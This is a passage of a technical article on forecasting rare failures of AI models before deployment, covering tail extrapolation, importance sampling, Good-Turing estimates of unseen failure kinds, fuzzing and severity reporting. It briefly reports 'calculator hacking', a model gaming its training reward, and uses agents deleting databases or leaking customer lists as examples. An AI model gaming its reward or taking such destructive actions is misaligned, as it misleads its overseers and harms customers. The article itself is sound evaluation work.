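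People could not label that many answers. With its 2,000 reviews, the company could label 20 answers to each of 100 prompts, but a prompt that fails 1% of the time would have an 82% chance of showing no failures in 20 answers. An automatic judge could label more answers, but its mistakes could create a false tail of prompts that seem to fail often. If 1,000 harmless prompts get 100 answers each, and the judge wrongly flags 1% of the answers, the ten worst-looking prompts will have at least four flags each, and the company would fit its line to those mistakes.

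Angell and colleagues used importance sampling to estimate the probability of any harmful answer, instead of the probability of a fixed sentence. They randomly assigned 30% of the 7,725 prompts from their rewording test (25 per request) to evaluation and the other 70% to a simulated deployment. If $F(\tau)$ is the share of evaluation prompts whose probability of a harmful answer is at most $\tau$, the chance that the worst of $n$ new prompts exceeds $\tau$ is $1-F(\tau)^n$. The predictions matched the deployment set well. This was an easier test than Jones and colleagues' because nearly every request had some of its rewordings in the evaluation set. The formula also can't predict probabilities above the highest one in the evaluation set.

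### When the forecasts fail

The forecast depends on the tail staying straight beyond the tested prompts, and on those prompts including the kinds that will matter. If one prompt in 10,000 belongs to a particularly dangerous kind, a test of 1,000 prompts has a 90% chance of containing none, and the line would then describe only the safer kinds. A million prompts would contain about 100 of the dangerous kind.

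*Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) tested the forecast on real user prompts marked as toxic in WildChat, a public dataset. It estimated the probability that each of 11 open models would begin its answer with an offensive word. When the line was fitted to 44 prompts, every model had some deployment sizes at which the forecast was too low. At each model's worst size, the actual probability was typically between 5 and 246 times the forecast. Larger models were not consistently easier or harder to predict.

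This is strong evidence against trusting a forecast from a few dozen prompts, but it doesn't show that the method always underestimates. With 5,000 prompts in the fit and 50,000 in the deployment set, the forecast was too high on average for four of the five scores that Schwarzer and Niekum tested. For one of those scores, the probability of harmful words, the forecast was too low with 1,000 prompts in the fit, slightly too high with 5,000 and much too high with 25,000. The company can't correct for this error because its direction changes with the size of the test.

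Schwarzer and Niekum also show that fitting a line to only ten scores tends to make the forecast too high even when the tail is perfectly straight. That probably explains part of the upward bias in the original results. A tail that bends, or a rare kind of prompt missing from the test, can outweigh this bias and make the forecast too low.

Jones and colleagues also assume that the mix of prompts stays the same. They did not test a changed mix, and they acknowledge that attackers may adapt to a new model. Schwarzer and Niekum tested such a change in an artificial game where users try to extract a password. When they fitted the line only to the mildest family of prompts and used the others as the deployment set, the squared forecast error rose from 3.08 to 13.83.

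Ordinary use may change more slowly. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) had a newer model write the next reply in ChatGPT conversations from an earlier release, then compared the predicted rates of 20 kinds of misbehaviour with the rates after release. For GPT-5.4, they estimated that the change in conversations since the earlier model would by itself have made the predicted rates wrong by a factor of at most about 2.5.

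Their largest error was for "calculator hacking", a way of gaming the training reward. They predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 and measured 35.2, about 21 times as many. They attribute this mainly to differences between the simulated tools and the real ones. So even with the right prompts, a test can miss most cases of a failure if the simulated environment differs from the real one.

The 2.5-fold figure describes average rates in ordinary ChatGPT use, so it can't be applied to the worst prompt. Schwarzer and Niekum prove that two sets of prompts can be nearly identical by standard statistical measures and still differ by any amount in their extremes, if the deployment is large enough. For example, a few attackers could supply all the worst prompts while hardly changing the average prompt.

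### Many kinds of failure, each rare

A reviewer who has found 20 failures may want to know how many kinds of failure she has not yet seen. Suppose 12 kinds appear once, two appear twice and one appears four times. The *Good-Turing estimate* of the chance that the next failure will be of a new kind is the number of kinds seen once divided by the number of failures. Here it is 12/20, or 60%.

To see why, we can hide one of the 20 failures and compare it with the other 19. It is of a new kind only if it is the sole example of its kind, which is true of 12 of the 20. So a failure found after 19 others would have been of a new kind about 60% of the time.

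The algebra gives the same answer. Let kind $j$ make up a share $p_j$ of all failures. After $n$ random failures, the expected chance that the next is of an unseen kind is

$$U_n = \sum_j p_j(1-p_j)^n ,$$

since kind $j$ must be absent from the first $n$ and then occur. The expected number of kinds seen exactly once, $f_1$, is

$$E[f_1] = \sum_j n\,p_j(1-p_j)^{n-1}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad \frac{E[f_1]}{n} = \sum_j p_j(1-p_j)^{n-1} = U_{n-1} .$$

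The ratio $f_1/n$ therefore estimates the chance that the next failure after the first $n-1$ is of a new kind, which is only slightly higher than the chance after $n$. We can calculate this ratio without knowing how many kinds exist or how common each one is.

With 20 failures, the estimate has a standard error of about 15 percentage points, so the true chance could be anywhere from about 30% to 90%. Even this rough estimate is enough to conclude that the pilot has not found most of the ways the agent fails. If the 20 failures came from 300 tasks, each further task has about a 4% chance of exposing a new kind of failure, or about one new kind for every 25 reviews.

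The total number of kinds is much harder to estimate. One formula, which ecologists developed for counting species, is

$$\hat S = S + \frac{n-1}{n}\cdot\frac{f_1^2}{2f_2},$$

where $S$ is the number of kinds found and $f_2$ is the number of kinds found exactly twice. Here it gives about 49 kinds, of which the reviewer has seen 15. If one failure of the commonest kind had instead been a third example of a kind seen twice, the estimate would jump to 83.

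### Good-Turing in software testing

*Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) credits Böhme with observing that software testing resembles discovering species. *STADS* (2018) applies the idea to fuzzing, in which a program called a fuzzer runs another program on very many randomly altered inputs. Each path an input takes through the tested program counts as a species, and a path that crashes is a different species from one that doesn't.

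In one example, a fuzzer tested a program that reads images. After 12 hours it had tried 63.6 million inputs, and 447 of the paths it had found had each been taken by only one input. The estimated chance that the next input would reveal a new path was therefore 447 divided by 63.6 million, or about 7 in a million. After 24 hours the estimate had fallen to 0.8 in a million, so the tester could expect to need about 1.3 million more inputs to find another path. The time since the last discovery, which the fuzzer normally displays, was a far worse guide. The chance it implied sometimes changed by a factor of 10,000 within seconds.

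The fuzzer never crashed the program. A new kind of crash would be a new species, so the Good-Turing estimate of the chance of finding any new species is an upper limit on the chance of finding a new crash. After the first 12 hours, though, the rule of three would give a limit about 150 times lower for random, independent inputs. The Good-Turing estimate is more useful for measuring how much of the program's behaviour remains unexplored, which the rule of three can't do.

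A fuzzer also changes its inputs in response to what it has found, which can make forecasts inaccurate. Ten minutes into the run, the method predicted that the share of the program's code covered by the tests would rise from 70.5% to 71.7% in the next five minutes, but it rose to 83.3%.

A program can identify paths exactly, while a reviewer has to decide which AI failures are of the same kind. Nearly every failure will be unique if she groups them by exact tool and error message, but none will be if she puts them all under "wrong action". The company should write down the rule for grouping failures before the review and have a second person apply it to the same 20 failures. The estimate also requires randomly chosen failures, so failures from user complaints can't simply be added to the count.

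The pilot can put an upper bound on the rate of any one kind of failure that someone named in advance. If the agent deletes no databases in 300 random tasks, the upper bound on the rate of such deletions is 1%. That bound doesn't apply to all unseen kinds of failure combined. Their combined rate can be higher because many kinds, each too rare to appear in the pilot, can add up. The Good-Turing estimate of it is 4% of tasks.

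### Reporting by severity

Because a small pilot can't measure the total cost, the company should report how often failures of each severity occur. For the table, reviewers read 300 random agent tasks and sorted the failures into severity classes fixed beforehand. The last two columns, which the company can't see, show the average result for its 10,000 agent tasks under the Pareto distribution.

| Cost of the failure | Found in 300 tasks | Upper bound on the rate | Failures the bound allows in 10,000 tasks | Average number | Share of total cost |
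|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| $100 to $1,000 | 19 | 9.2% | 920 | 609 | 37% |
| $1,000 to $10,000 | 1 | 1.6% | 160 | 38 | 23% |
| Over $10,000 | 0 | 1.0% | 99 | 3 | 40% |

All three bounds are correct, but the bound for the most harmful class is more than 30 times the average number. Each bound holds at 95% confidence on its own. To be 95% sure that all three hold, the company could use 98.3% confidence for each, which raises the last bound to about 1.4%.

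Converting these counts into money requires an upper limit on the cost of one failure. If that limit is $1 million, the last row allows losses of up to $99 million, compared with an average total of about $390,000. This range is too wide to be much use for predicting losses, but it is less misleading than multiplying 650 failures by the pilot's average of $340.

The company also needs a separate search for severe failures. Reviewers reading at random would find one failure costing more than $10,000 in about every 3,900 agent tasks. The search can start with refunds, large database deletions and the automatic judge's most serious flags. It gives only a minimum count, so the company should leave these cases out of the estimated rate.

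For some tasks, the company can tell how much harm is possible before anyone reads them. Suppose 200 of the 10,000 tasks let the agent delete customer records or make payments above $10,000, and no other task could cause a loss that large. If people read all 200, the failure count for those tasks has no sampling error, although reviewers can still overlook a failure.

Reviewing all of those tasks also makes the rest easier to estimate. If the remaining costs follow the same distribution below $10,000, their mean is about $363 per failure. The standard error of the estimated mean is then $150 with a sample of 20 failures and $67 with 100. Halving the error now takes four times as many failures, rather than 64 times as many. Because each remaining loss has a ceiling, the company can also use auditors' bounds for partial errors.

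This works only if the company has identified every way a task could cause a large loss. For example, a task with permission to send email might leak a customer list. If the company sorted tasks only by whether they involved payments or deletions, that task would be in the group it believed was safe.

For prompts, the company can report the highest failure probabilities it measured and test the extrapolation on its own data. With 10,000 measured prompts, it can fit the line to 1,000 of them, forecast the highest failure probability among the other 9,000, and publish the forecast error. For kinds of failure it has not seen, it can report the lowest rate at which it would probably have detected them. Before the GPT-5.4 results were available, Williams and colleagues registered a prediction that no new kind of misaligned behaviour would occur in ChatGPT traffic at or above about 0.003%. Such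 a prediction can be proved wrong, but it does not cover behaviour rarer than the threshold.
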